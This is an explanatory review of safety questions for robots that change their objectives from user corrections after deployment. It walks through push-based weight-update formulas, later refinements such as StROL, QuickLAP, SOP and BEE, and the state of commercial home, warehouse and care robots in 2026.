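# Safety of robots that change their objectives from user feedback after deployment

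## What it means for a robot to change its objective in use

Most robots keep the objectives their makers gave them until the maker ships new software. A smaller group, so far mostly in research laboratories, revise their objectives while they work, using the reactions of people around them as evidence of what those people want. Their safety is a newer subject than general robot safety, which developed around fences, emergency stops and limits on speed and force.

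For example, a robot arm in a kitchen carries a cup of coffee from the machine to the table every morning, and the shortest path passes over an open laptop. One morning the owner pushes the arm aside by hand so that the cup travels around the laptop. The next day the arm carries the cup around the laptop without anyone touching it.

For that to happen, something inside the robot must have changed. The robot's *objective*, or reward function, is the rule it uses to score possible behaviour, and it tries to act in ways that score highly. The objective depends on *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as the length of a path or how much of it lies above the laptop. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how much the feature counts and whether it raises or lowers the score. The *policy* is the part of the robot that turns what it senses into movements. *Feedback*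 is anything a user does that the robot learns from, whether pushing it, complaining aloud, giving a rating or taking the controls. A *correction*, such as the owner's push, is feedback given during a task to change what the robot is doing.

Some invented numbers show how small the change can be. Say the direct route is 1.0 metre long and spends 0.3 metres above the laptop, while the detour is 1.4 metres long and never crosses it. Let the objective be

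score = −(path length) − *w* × (length above the laptop)

where *w* is the weight on crossing the laptop. With *w* = 0 the direct route scores −1.0 and the detour −1.4, so the coffee goes over the keyboard. With *w* = 2 the direct route drops to −1.6, the detour stays at −1.4, and the robot goes round. The switch comes at about *w* = 1.33. A push that moves *w* from 0 to 1 therefore changes the objective and leaves the robot's route exactly as it was, which means that watching the robot is not always enough to know whether it has learned something. (Getting from the force of a hand to a new value of *w* takes a formula of its own.)

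### Compliance, skill and a changed goal

From across the kitchen, three quite different responses to the push can look alike.

A robot can yield to a push without changing its objective. Many arms built to work near people give way when someone leans on them, because a stiff arm can hurt people. The controller treats the push as a disturbance, and the arm returns to its planned path when the person lets go. An owner who pushes the arm away from a laptop this morning will have to do it again tomorrow.

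Improving a skill has a longer-lasting effect, but it does not change the robot's objective. Over a hundred trips, the robot may learn to hold the cup level and brake more gently, but if *w* is still zero, it will keep carrying the coffee over the laptop.

A robot whose objective has changed also behaves differently in situations that its owner never corrected. If the owner has corrected it to carry coffee round a laptop, it will still go round the laptop when the laptop is moved to the other end of the counter. It will do the same when carrying soup, provided its features cover soup. A robot that had only memorised the corrected path would swerve round the empty patch of counter where the laptop used to be.

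These robots pose a distinct safety problem because their objectives change. An arm that only yields when pushed learns nothing that would need to be undone, and engineers can test a robot with a fixed objective against that objective. When user feedback changes the objective, it also changes the standard for testing the robot.

It can be hard to separate changing an objective from learning a skill, though. Many newer robots have no explicit objective, because engineers train the policy directly on recordings of people controlling a robot. Suppose the owner of such a robot briefly takes over its controls (an *intervention*) whenever the cup nears the laptop, and the robot then trains on those moments. The robot has no objective weights to edit, but afterwards it acts as if its objective included protecting laptops. Skill learning that changes a robot's effective objective raises the same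 safety questions as editing an objective weight.

Whether a robot has changed its objective depends little on where in the system the change occurs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, distinguishes between acting on a new observation, updating a memory, and retraining the model's parameters, which are the internal numbers of a neural network. A stored note to keep drinks away from the laptop could change a robot's objective for years without changing any parameters, while retraining may only steady the robot's grip.

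### Why let a robot go on learning after delivery

A robot may need to change its objective in use because its designer cannot know that one household keeps a laptop on the counter, or that the person next door wants the cup on the left because of a bad shoulder. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for the research organisation Epoch AI, contrast factories, which companies can design around their robots, with homes, which change constantly. They add that no user would want to retrain a robot after buying new pots and pans. Home robots therefore need to adapt without asking much of their owners, but a robot that learns from little feedback has to infer a lot from each push.

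*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper at one of the main machine learning conferences, makes the argument in general form. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It criticizes a habit it calls train-then-fix, in which engineers train a system, freeze it, deploy it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped far enough. Behdin and colleagues think this is a mistake whenever the world is too complicated for the system ever to reach the best possible policy and a reward signal keeps arriving after deployment. Under those conditions, the best system never stops learning, because a system that stops wastes information it already receives.

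One paper describes four kinds of change that a deployed system can face. The system's own actions change the conditions it meets next. Conditions also drift for other reasons, such as wear in a joint. Situations arise that training didn't cover. Finally, goals change when the people in charge revise their priorities or a regulator changes the rules.

Behdin and colleagues' best evidence comes from commercial software. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and takes an hour and a half to two hours to deploy an update and collect data for the next one. Learning this way, it showed 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft began letting the algorithm that matches drivers to riders learn in service, and it credits this with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. For machines with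 moving parts, Behdin and colleagues offer a small simulation of a rusting pendulum. As friction built up in the joint, a frozen policy failed, while a policy that kept learning maintained its performance.

This carries over to the coffee and laptop example less than the slogan suggests. In the software cases, the company supplied a measure of success and the system got better at meeting it, which is skill improvement in the sense above. The rusting pendulum is also a matter of skill. Behdin and colleagues compare three main cases (Cursor, Lyft, and the transfer of robot policies from simulation to the real world), and evolving goals are not the main driver in any of them. They also limit their position to settings with a reward signal that can be trusted, and concede that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, gets sporadic feedback at best in a home. A push is a hint about what the reward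 should have been, not a reward in their sense, and the robot has to interpret it before learning from it.

Behdin and colleagues address the safety objection that engineers can exhaustively test a fixed policy before release, but not one that keeps changing. They answer that a fixed policy does not stay safe in a changing world, because it either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This seems right when a robot's joints wear, but the argument is weaker for objectives. A fixed objective usually goes out of date slowly as a household changes, and the maker can revise it in a tested update, whereas a badly learned objective can go wrong overnight.

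### What a wrong lesson costs when the learner has a body

A programmer can dismiss a bad code suggestion with a keystroke. Łysoń (2026), in *Amazon ma już milion robotów*, an article for the Polish technology site CHIP, writes that errors by a text or image generator usually waste a few minutes and some electricity, but that completely different rules apply to a motorised machine of several dozen kilograms that moves among people. In CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, Ken Goldberg, who researches robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, said that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall, may thrash about and hit someone as they try to get up, and can pinch anyone who tries to lift them. He would not want one near a small child.

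Physical errors, such as spilling coffee on a laptop, also tend to be harder to undo than a bad code suggestion, which a programmer can delete. Gao and colleagues point out that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan, and that every real attempt uses time, equipment and often a person's effort.

The number of users and interactions probably also makes a large difference. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so a harmful update should show up in the statistics within hours, and the harm is spread over so many users that each loses very little. Lyft could alternate between its old and new algorithms in live service and measure which did better before a global rollout. A household robot may get a handful of corrections a week from two or three people. That is too few people to average out a misread correction,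 and an accident may be the first sign of the error.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, including avoiding collisions and coping with falls and hardware faults. Those protections matter whatever the robot's objective, but a robot whose joints and sensors all work perfectly can still ruin a laptop or leave a patient's medicine out of reach if its objective is wrong.

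### Homes, warehouses and care in late 2026

Very little live learning of objectives has reached customers. Makers' announcements and press coverage through November 2026 revealed no general-purpose home robot that changes its objective on the spot because its owner pushed it or complained. Companies instead sell or promise learning that goes through the maker, often starting with a remote operator.

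The clearest example is NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy" that grows over time. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X expert supervises the robot remotely, which gets the chore done and helps NEO learn it. The Robot Report, a trade publication, relays the company's statement that NEO's abilities will grow with every software update. Autonomy has been slow to arrive. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, recounted a 2025 test by a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in which NEO did none of its tasks on its own. A year after the test, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, still described a robot that works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X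 planned deliveries by December 2026 and, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*, had not specified which functions would run without help at launch. A 1X press release is headlined with the claim that NEO is "Starting to Learn On Its Own", but this refers to the robot's world model, a network that predicts how a scene will unfold and derives actions from the prediction, and has no evident connection with owners' corrections.

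Tau Robotics, a start-up in San Francisco, rents out cleaning humanoids at $30 an hour. *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (Min, 2026) reported in September that they had cleaned more than 50 homes in about a month, with a trained operator controlling each robot remotely, and that the company trains its models on the recordings. It is a little unclear how much the operator does. In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said that a human and an AI control each robot jointly. He told CBS News that people mostly direct it on matters such as where to vacuum. He expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029. In Shenzhen, X Square sends a professional cleaner out with its cleaning robot. Shenzhen Daily's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) lists communicating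 with clients among the cleaner's duties, so a resident can take a complaint to a person.

Other makers are building the same kind of data route from customer to company on a larger scale. Figure, a US humanoid company, advertises that its whole fleet can upload terabytes of data for continuous learning, and its account of its production line describes each robot as a data-collection engine as well as a product. Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is further from reaching customers. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) names hands, durability and AI as the obstacles.

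Warehouses have far more working robots, and those robots have even less need to infer what people want. Rivière and Denain rate warehouse picking as in full commercial use, with reliability above 99%, and most household tasks as short of that. One of their examples, Amazon's Vulcan arm, stows and picks goods in a zone that people stay out of, and calls for a human when it cannot handle an item. Amazon's DeepFleet model, which coordinates robot traffic, will improve over time from data on how inventory moves, according to The Robot Report, but its aim remains faster travel. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, but an instruction specifies what a robot should do now and need not change how it scores behaviour afterwards. Humanoids remain a very small part of this market.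 Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) lists nine committed facilities but only one customer-confirmed deployment for Agility Robotics, whose revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362. I found no warehouse product that learns new objectives from the workers around it.

Care robots are harder to judge. Tau mentions elderly care as a plan. The makers of PARO, a robotic baby seal for people with dementia, have long advertised that it learns from petting, so it would count as learning from users on site. But its objective seems fixed, because it repeats whatever behavior got it petted. It is unclear whether any robot that lifts, feeds or fetches for patients learns from them in service.

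The people who teach today's commercial humanoids are largely paid operators, and the company can test what a robot has learned from their corrections before releasing the next version. Gao and colleagues say that newly trained parameters must be validated before release. A robot that learned in a user's kitchen would have to do without the company's check or carry a substitute on board. Almost all the evidence on how such robots behave comes from a few small laboratory studies, and product law has only begun to deal with machines that change after sale.

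The process is a loop, whether it takes seconds at the counter or months through the maker's servers. A person gives feedback, such as a push. The robot or the maker's software interprets the push as evidence of what the person wants and updates the objective to fit. The robot then behaves differently, for example by carrying the coffee around the laptop. The person reacts to the new route or lets it pass, and either response can serve as new feedback. Each update starts from the objective the last one produced, so a misreading in the second week affects what the owner has a chance to correct in the third.

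## How a push becomes a new objective

The conference paper *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard formula for turning the force of a push into a new weight in the robot's objective. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, gives the full account and includes two user studies. Earlier methods could also learn from a corrected path, but only between attempts at a task, whereas this formula changes the objective while the arm is still moving.

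People rarely push a robot for no reason, so a push probably means that the robot's path is wrong. The robot chose that path because it scored best under its objective, so the objective is probably wrong too.

### From a hand to a wanted path

The method starts from an objective that is a weighted sum. For a whole path, the score is

score = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

where each Φ is the total of one feature along the path and each θ is its weight. (The coffee example put a minus sign in front of *w*. Here the weight itself is negative when people dislike a feature.) The designer chooses the features. The user has true weights in mind, which the robot cannot observe, and would also prefer not to have to push at all. Each push is therefore a clue to a hidden quantity.

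To learn from a push, the robot needs a model of how people push. Losey and colleagues assume that people are roughly rational, so the probability of a push grows exponentially with how much it would improve the score under the true weights. In this model, people often make small mistakes but rarely large ones.

The next difficulty is that a push happens at one moment and one place, while the objective scores whole paths. So the method spreads the force along the plan:

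wanted path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

U holds the user's force at the current moment and zeros at every other moment, μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours. Suppose a push moves the middle point of a five-point path by 10 centimetres. With the version of A used in the experiments, the two neighbouring points move 5 centimetres each and the ends stay still. Without those links, only the middle point would move, and the robot would compare its plan with a path with a spike in it.

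This wanted path is the method's estimate of what the user would have drawn, and everything the robot learns from the push depends on that estimate.

### The update

The robot now has two paths and can total up the features on each. It changes its weights by this rule:

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of the wanted path − feature totals of the planned path)

The number α is the learning rate. The weight on a feature goes up if the wanted path has more of that feature than the planned path, and down if it has less.

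The rule comes out of a small optimisation problem. Write ΔΦ for the difference in feature totals. The robot looks for the weights θ that make the wanted path beat the planned one by as much as possible, minus a penalty for moving far from the old weights:

maximise θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / 2α

Without the penalty, the problem would have no solution, because larger weights would always widen the gap. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ_old + αΔΦ, which is the rule above. So a larger α also means the designer trusts the weights the robot started with less.

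The formula has effects that an owner might not expect. A hard shove bends the path more than a nudge, so it changes the weights more. The robot repeats the update at every timestep, so a long push changes the weights many times. The formula sets no upper limit on a weight. If nobody pushes, the two paths are identical and the weights don't change, so the robot learns nothing from an owner who watches it and is satisfied.

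After each update, the robot searches for the path that scores best under the new weights. It follows that path with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to the plan. In Losey and colleagues' method, the robot replans from the start of the task each time, although replanning from the arm's current position would be quicker. If the plan always began wherever the person had pushed the arm, they would feel no resistance and could not tell by touch whether they needed to push again.

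Replanning lets the robot apply what it learned from a push to other parts of the task. In one simulated example, a robot has to pass two obstacles, and a push away from the first also makes it stay farther from the second. The group compared this robot with one that kept the path produced by each push as its new plan. In a simulated version of the laptop task, the learning robot followed the user's preferred path on its own after four corrections. The other robot needed more corrections and more effort from the user.

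Some newer systems are designed to respond more narrowly to a push. In *MOMO* (2026), a framework for adapting robot skills by touch, speech and a graphical interface, a sustained push adds new points to the stored movement near the place of contact and leaves distant parts of the path unchanged. A robot that adapts this way won't learn to avoid laptops in general, but it also won't learn something false about laptops and apply it across the kitchen.

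### The shortcuts that make it fast enough

A robot arm that responds to a person's push has to finish these computations within milliseconds to seconds. The full problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden, and solving it exactly is far too slow. Losey and colleagues cite a 2017 solver that could not exactly solve even a toy problem with a four-dimensional state within one second.

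Losey and colleagues' largest simplification is to plan as if the true weights were about to become known at the next timestep. This separates planning from learning, so the robot picks the best path for its current weights and learns if the user pushes it. It never tries a movement just to learn the user's reaction, and it never plans around future human input. They consider the last point desirable, since a robot shouldn't count on a person to move its arm for it. Ignoring future input also means that the planner cannot favour a path because it would provoke or avoid a push.

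The robot also keeps only a single best guess at the weights, where a full solution would keep a probability for every possible set. This takes much less computation, but the guess doesn't record whether a weight was learned from fifty pushes or one. Losey and O'Malley's *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) recovers some of this information with a Kalman filter, a standard tool that updates each weight's estimate and its uncertainty together. Once the user stops correcting it, the robot can then avoid behaviour that depends on preferences it is unsure of. The evidence for this variant came from simulated users.

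Other shortcuts replace a full policy with one planned path, and treat each push as independent of the ones before it.

The group tested the effect of the shortcuts in a simulation of a point moving on a plane, comparing their method with a slower one that kept full probabilities. When the simulated user pushed in the way the model assumes, normalised regret (the shortfall from the best achievable score) was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slow one. The difference is small, but the comparison was lenient because the slow method also planned as if the weights were about to become known and had only two possible weights to choose between.

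### One push in numbers

Suppose the arm carrying coffee past the laptop is learning weights for two features, closeness to the laptop and height above the table. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. A third feature, path length, has a fixed weight, so the robot initially takes the direct route. The owner pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the cup dips slightly.

| | Closeness to laptop | Height above table |
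|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wanted path | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Difference | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| New weights, all at once | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| New weights, one at a time | −0.2 | 0 |

The basic rule, which Losey and colleagues call all-at-once learning, changes the weight of every feature that the push changed. The robot learns to stay away from the laptop, as the owner intended, but also to carry the cup lower, which the owner didn't intend.

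A weight of −0.05 on height is small next to one of −0.2, but its effect depends on how else the available paths differ. Before the push, height didn't affect which path the robot took. Now, whenever two paths are equally long and equally far from the laptop, it takes the lower one, which could matter on a counter with wine glasses on it. The owner has no reason to suspect the change, because the push visibly did what they wanted.

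The group's remedy is one-at-a-time learning, which assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any moment, though which one may change. Ideally the robot would find the weight change that best explains the push, but that calculation is again too slow, so it updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the table, that feature is closeness to the laptop, so the weight on height stays at 0.

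The rule works as long as the intended change is bigger than the accidental one. Suppose the owner is tired and leans on the arm, so that the wanted path scores 0.7 for closeness and 0.1 for height. The differences are then −0.1 and −0.5. One-at-a-time learning gives weights of 0 and −0.25, so the robot learns only the accidental change. All-at-once learning gives −0.05 and −0.25, which is also poor but moves the laptop weight in the right direction.

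The group tested both rules on simulated users, who wanted the cup nearer the table. The two rules did equally well when the user pushed perfectly. With a clumsy user who tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the all-at-once robot needed correcting during 5.24 timesteps on average, and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. Much of the difference came from early pushes that taught the all-at-once robot a preference about distance from the person, which the user then had to undo.

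### Tests with people

The first user study tested whether learning from pushes is useful at all. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, worked with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each participant tried every task twice with a robot that learned from pushes and twice with one that yielded to them, then returned to its original plan. The researchers chose the correct objective themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand.

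People pushed the learning robot less hard and for less time than the yielding one, and it followed the desired path more closely. All three differences were large and statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the yielding robot.

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable than the yielding one. When asked whether it was easy to anticipate how the robot would respond to corrections, they gave the learning robot 4.7 and the yielding robot 4.9, a difference well within chance. One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. People may also have improved slightly with the yielding robot on their second attempt, but not with the learning one. The lack of improvement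 in predictability may be the study's most important result for safety. People could get the behaviour they wanted without being able to foresee what a push would do, and they would need that foresight to notice early that the robot had learned the wrong lesson.

In the second study, twelve people compared the two update rules on the same kind of arm. The robot's objective had three features: path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup. In the easier task only the height weight was wrong, and in the harder one the angle weight was wrong too. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked.

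On the harder task, one-at-a-time learning produced weights significantly closer to the correct ones. On the easier task, the results were mixed. The one-at-a-time robot was better at leaving the cup's angle alone, but it ended up significantly further from the correct height, which was the only thing participants had to teach. This was probably because the rule ignored the height correction whenever a push tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

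Across both tasks, one-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo mistakes. But they did not spend less time correcting the robot or use less force, so the reduction seen in simulation did not occur with real people.

These are small, single-session studies. Nearly all the participants had technical training, the robot had two or three easily understood features, and the participants knew exactly what to teach. An owner at home has none of these advantages, and the robot may lack the feature the owner cares about. No one tested how the robot would behave with the learned weights a week later in a rearranged kitchen.

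### Corrections that only make sense together

Both update rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet patch on the table. The user wants the bag somewhere else and doesn't want it squeezed or stretched, but can only push one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm away from the wet patch squeezes the bag, and then pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push alone concludes that the user doesn't mind the bag being squeezed.

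Their method scores the whole series of pushes against each candidate set of weights. For each set, it adds up the scores of the successive bent paths, giving earlier ones less influence, and subtracts the total effort of pushing. It then compares the result with the best score the same number of pushes could have achieved if those weights were true. Weights become more probable when the user's pushes come close to that best score, and less probable when some of the pushes would be pointless under those weights.

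Finding the best series of pushes is slow because it means choosing when and how to push. The researchers compute it in advance for a set of candidate weights and store the results. During the task, the robot only has to evaluate the pushes it receives, so it can learn before the task ends.

Nine people each did the grocery task five times with two real robot arms. The robot had to identify the correct objective from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it used all the pushes together and 53% when it used only the final path. When it treated each push separately, it succeeded 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. In some cases it started with the right answer and moved away from it after more pushes.

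The advantage of considering the whole series of corrections depends on the task. Li and colleagues also ran a web study in which 15 people steered simulated robots with arrow keys. With a single robot, considering only the final path worked about as well, because people could correct nearly everything by the end. Considering the series helped when the robots moved as a pair and no final path could show everything the user wanted.

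Relying on stored answers limits what a user can teach the robot. The robot in the study chose among three objectives that the researchers had written down, so a user could not teach it a fourth. The original rule can reach any combination of weights.

### Reshaping the rule for clumsy users

Another way to handle imperfect pushes is to change the update itself. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) applies a method from control theory for checking whether a disturbed system will settle back to rest. Here the system is the robot's set of weights, and the resting point is the user's true weights. If the user always pushes too hard, the weights may never settle, and the robot may swing between avoiding an object and approaching it.

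The condition for convergence is that each update brings the robot's weights closer to the true ones:

‖true weights − new weights‖ < ‖true weights − old weights‖

Suppose the coffee owner's true weights are −0.4 for closeness to the laptop and 0 for height. The robot's weights start at (0, 0), a distance of 0.4 from the true ones. After the ordinary push in the table, the all-at-once rule leaves them about 0.21 away, so the condition holds even though the robot has learned an incorrect weight for height. After the tired push, both rules make the robot worse, leaving its weights 0.43 away with all-at-once learning and 0.47 away with one-at-a-time learning.

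StROL is designed to make the condition hold for as many different pushes as possible. It keeps the original update and adds a correction term computed by a small neural network. Before deployment, the designer supplies a prior over the objectives users are likely to have and a model of how users push, including their errors. The network is trained on pushes simulated from both. In effect, it learns to correct the update so that an ambiguous push moves the robot towards a plausible objective. For example, if the prior is that people either want the robot to avoid laptops or don't care about them, the robot will learn avoidance from a whole range of sideways pushes. With the original update alone, it might have learned different objectives from two nearly identical pushes.

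In a study at Virginia Tech, 12 people taught a robot arm to carry a cup around a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with one-at-a-time learning and with a rule that ignores pushes the known features can't explain. Participants spent less time correcting the StROL robot, and its final behaviour was closer to what they were teaching. With the other two rules, some people pushed for a long time with little effect, and some gave up after a few corrections.

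Part of that advantage came from information the other rules didn't have. Two of the three tasks were in StROL's prior, so the robot already had a good idea of what people might want. In simulations where the prior was wrong, StROL did only about as well as the older rules. Mehta and colleagues report that it still outperformed them with an accurate prior and an inaccurate model of the user, or with an accurate model and no prior.

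Checking the convergence condition requires the true weights, which are available in simulation but not in someone's kitchen. Training makes the condition hold for many simulated pushes, but nothing guarantees that it will hold for a particular owner. A strong correction term can also restrict the robot to objectives its designer expected. The researchers limited the term so that it could never exceed the original update, and they warn that without such a limit a user may be unable to teach anything outside the prior. That would be a serious fault for an owner with an unusual need, such as a cup that must always arrive on the left.

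### Words, moved objects and timing

Since 2025, several groups have looked for extra evidence about what a correction means. The most direct source is speech. In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the user pushes and talks at the same time, and a large language model receives the words along with the change in features that the push caused. The model returns the features the user seems to mean, a suggested change for each weight, and a confidence in each suggestion. If the coffee owner says "stay away from the laptop" while pushing, the height weight barely changes. When the words are vague, the push counts for more.

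Knowing which feature the user meant may not be enough for a robot to learn the right weights. In a simulated arm task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.100 when the language model only picked out the relevant features. It fell to 0.044 when the model also suggested how far to change them. In a simulated driving task with a traffic cone and a puddle, picking out the features cut the error from 0.59 to 0.30, and the full method cut it to 0.08. One-at-a-time learning relies entirely on choosing the right feature, so the arm result suggests that this approach is limited even when it chooses correctly.

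Fifteen non-experts then used the system in a driving simulator with a real steering wheel. They found it more understandable and collaborative than one that learned from steering corrections alone, and it learned more accurately. Predictability again did not improve significantly. Speed is also a practical problem, because recording, transcribing and interpreting a remark took roughly three to six seconds, while the whole movement in the Berkeley experiments lasted only 15 seconds. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models to bring the delay below one second.

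When a user drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture, and any of these could be the reason for the correction. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the user moves the laptop instead. The system replays the robot's motion unchanged in extended reality while the user rearranges the virtual objects until the motion is acceptable. Because the user has moved only the laptop, the correction must be about the laptop.

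They tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models inferred from movements of the arm that the laptop was the reason, but one did from movements of the laptop. The researchers produced all the examples themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether people would find it natural to correct a robot by moving objects.

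The timing of a correction is also evidence of what the user wants, but the original formula ignores it, along with the time the person spent watching without stepping in. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that timing helped a model infer where the user wanted the arm to go from the first instant of a correction, but added little once the correction was complete. They also note that, in their earlier work, people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seemed more competent. An early push may therefore reflect what the person expected of the robot more than how bad its path was.

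A follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), used 876 corrections that 120 people had given to a robot arm, far more than the Berkeley studies collected. It assumes that the person found the robot's behaviour steadily worse in the period before a push, so it treats that period as a series of comparisons in which earlier behaviour is preferred to later behaviour. A model trained this way predicted how long it would be before the person intervened, with an average error of about a second, and it worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen.

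The same data raise a doubt about the weighted sum itself. Wang and Fitzgerald tried both a weighted sum of features and a small neural network as the learned objective, and measured how far each one's estimates of the user's goal were from the truth. In the best-performing version, the mismatch was 1.57 for the weighted sum and 0.07 for the network. The learned objective has not yet controlled a robot. The features also described the quality of the motion, such as how directly the arm approached its goal, so the result may not apply to laptops and table heights. If it does, designers will face an awkward choice, because a neural network lacks the weighted sum's separate number for the laptop, which someone can read and reset.

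## Where the objective sits in robots built on large pretrained models

Most new robots of 2025 and 2026 have no laptop weight that anyone can read or reset. Their policy is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), most of these models respond only to the current images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions. When told to bring coffee, such a model produces movements like those in its training recordings, without scoring laptops separately.

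The instruction supplies part of the objective, and the network's parameters supply the rest. In some systems, most of the objective comes from the instruction and its context. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose AI model, GPT Astra, directed a humanoid with a fixed set of skills such as walking, grasping and opening drawers. When a person said they had forgotten their medicine, the model searched images from an earlier look round the kitchen, found the right drawer and sent the robot there. Nobody had trained the robot for that kitchen, and its aim came from the person's remark and the stored images.

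A correction to a robot built on a large pretrained model can be stored in the network's parameters, in a penalty outside the network, or in a memory that the network reads. The location affects whether an owner can see what the robot learned, whether anyone can undo it, and how far it spreads, but it doesn't determine whether the objective has changed.

A practical test for that is whether feedback changes how the robot chooses among options it could already carry out. The coffee arm could always take the detour, so if a correction makes it prefer the detour, its objective has changed. A robot that keeps missing a socket and then learns to hit it has only gained skill. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a simulated benchmark for personalised robots, covers some intermediate cases by keeping a task's goal fixed and varying the path or strategy that a user prefers. Such preferences belong to the objective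 because they favour one way of succeeding over another.

### Retraining the network

*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, shows how quickly a correction can change a network. Ten two-armed robots shared one policy network. Four of them restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes, while operators watched and took over when a robot was about to fail. At the end of each attempt, the robot uploaded a recording of its own movements and the operator's. A server drew training examples equally from the three tasks, mixing new recordings with older demonstrations, and adjusted the parameters to bring the network's output closer to what the operators had done. The server published new parameters every 25 training steps. The robots typically fetched them within seconds to tens of seconds and started using them between attempts.

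After three hours, the shared policy succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials, depending on the task. Corrections also improved performance far more than further demonstrations did. For a policy with less pretraining, three hours of robot operation with interventions raised success from 57% to 80%, while 80 extra hours of demonstrations raised it only from 58% to 61%. A company with robots in service therefore has a strong reason to collect its users' corrections.

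These were gains in skill, because the researchers had fixed what counted as success, such as folding and stacking a T-shirt within 500 seconds. But the training step only compares movements, so if the operators had also repeatedly steered the robots around open laptops, training would probably have changed the robots' objective without anyone deciding to change it.

Imitating every correction can also make a robot worse. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried plain imitation on a robot that already plugged in a phone charger 90% of the time, and its success rate fell to 63.3%. Their method, also developed at AgiBot, builds on the observation that people's corrections are consistent in some directions of movement and erratic in others.

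BEE leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small add-on policy that adjusts the movements the model proposes. A separate correction model learns from the operator's interventions. For each direction of movement, it predicts how a person would change the proposal and how much such changes tend to vary. The add-on then improves by trial and error while the training pushes it to respect a limit:

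average over directions of ((add-on's movement − predicted corrected movement) / predicted spread)² ≤ 0.3

Dividing by the spread gives the robot more freedom where people correct it less consistently. When the arm was plugging in the charger, corrections to its most variable joint were spread about three times as widely as those to its most consistent joint. The formula squares the ratio of deviation to spread, so the same deviation counts about nine times as much on the consistent joint.

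BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials on average across three real tasks and one simulated one. RLT, which trains on corrections without assessing their reliability, averaged 57.5%, DSRL, which uses no human corrections, averaged 42.1%, and the starting model averaged 38.8%. All the methods had the same small amount of robot data, which favours a method that learns fast. With about three times the data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger task. Zhao and colleagues also had to reconstruct RLT themselves because it has no public code.

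BEE, too, mostly improves the robot's skill. On three of the four tasks, an operator pressed a button when the robot succeeded, and on the fourth a camera measured how well a cloth lined up with its target. The corrections only guided the robot's search for success. But the same button could change the objective if the operator pressed it only when the charger arrived by a route they liked.

A user of SOP or BEE sees only the robot's changed behaviour, because neither system produces a statement of what it learned. To undo a correction, someone could switch off BEE's add-on and get the original model back, but would lose everything else the add-on had learned. Restoring an earlier version of SOP's network would discard what all ten robots had learned since. SOP keeps every recording, so a company could in principle delete one and retrain, though the experiments didn't include this.

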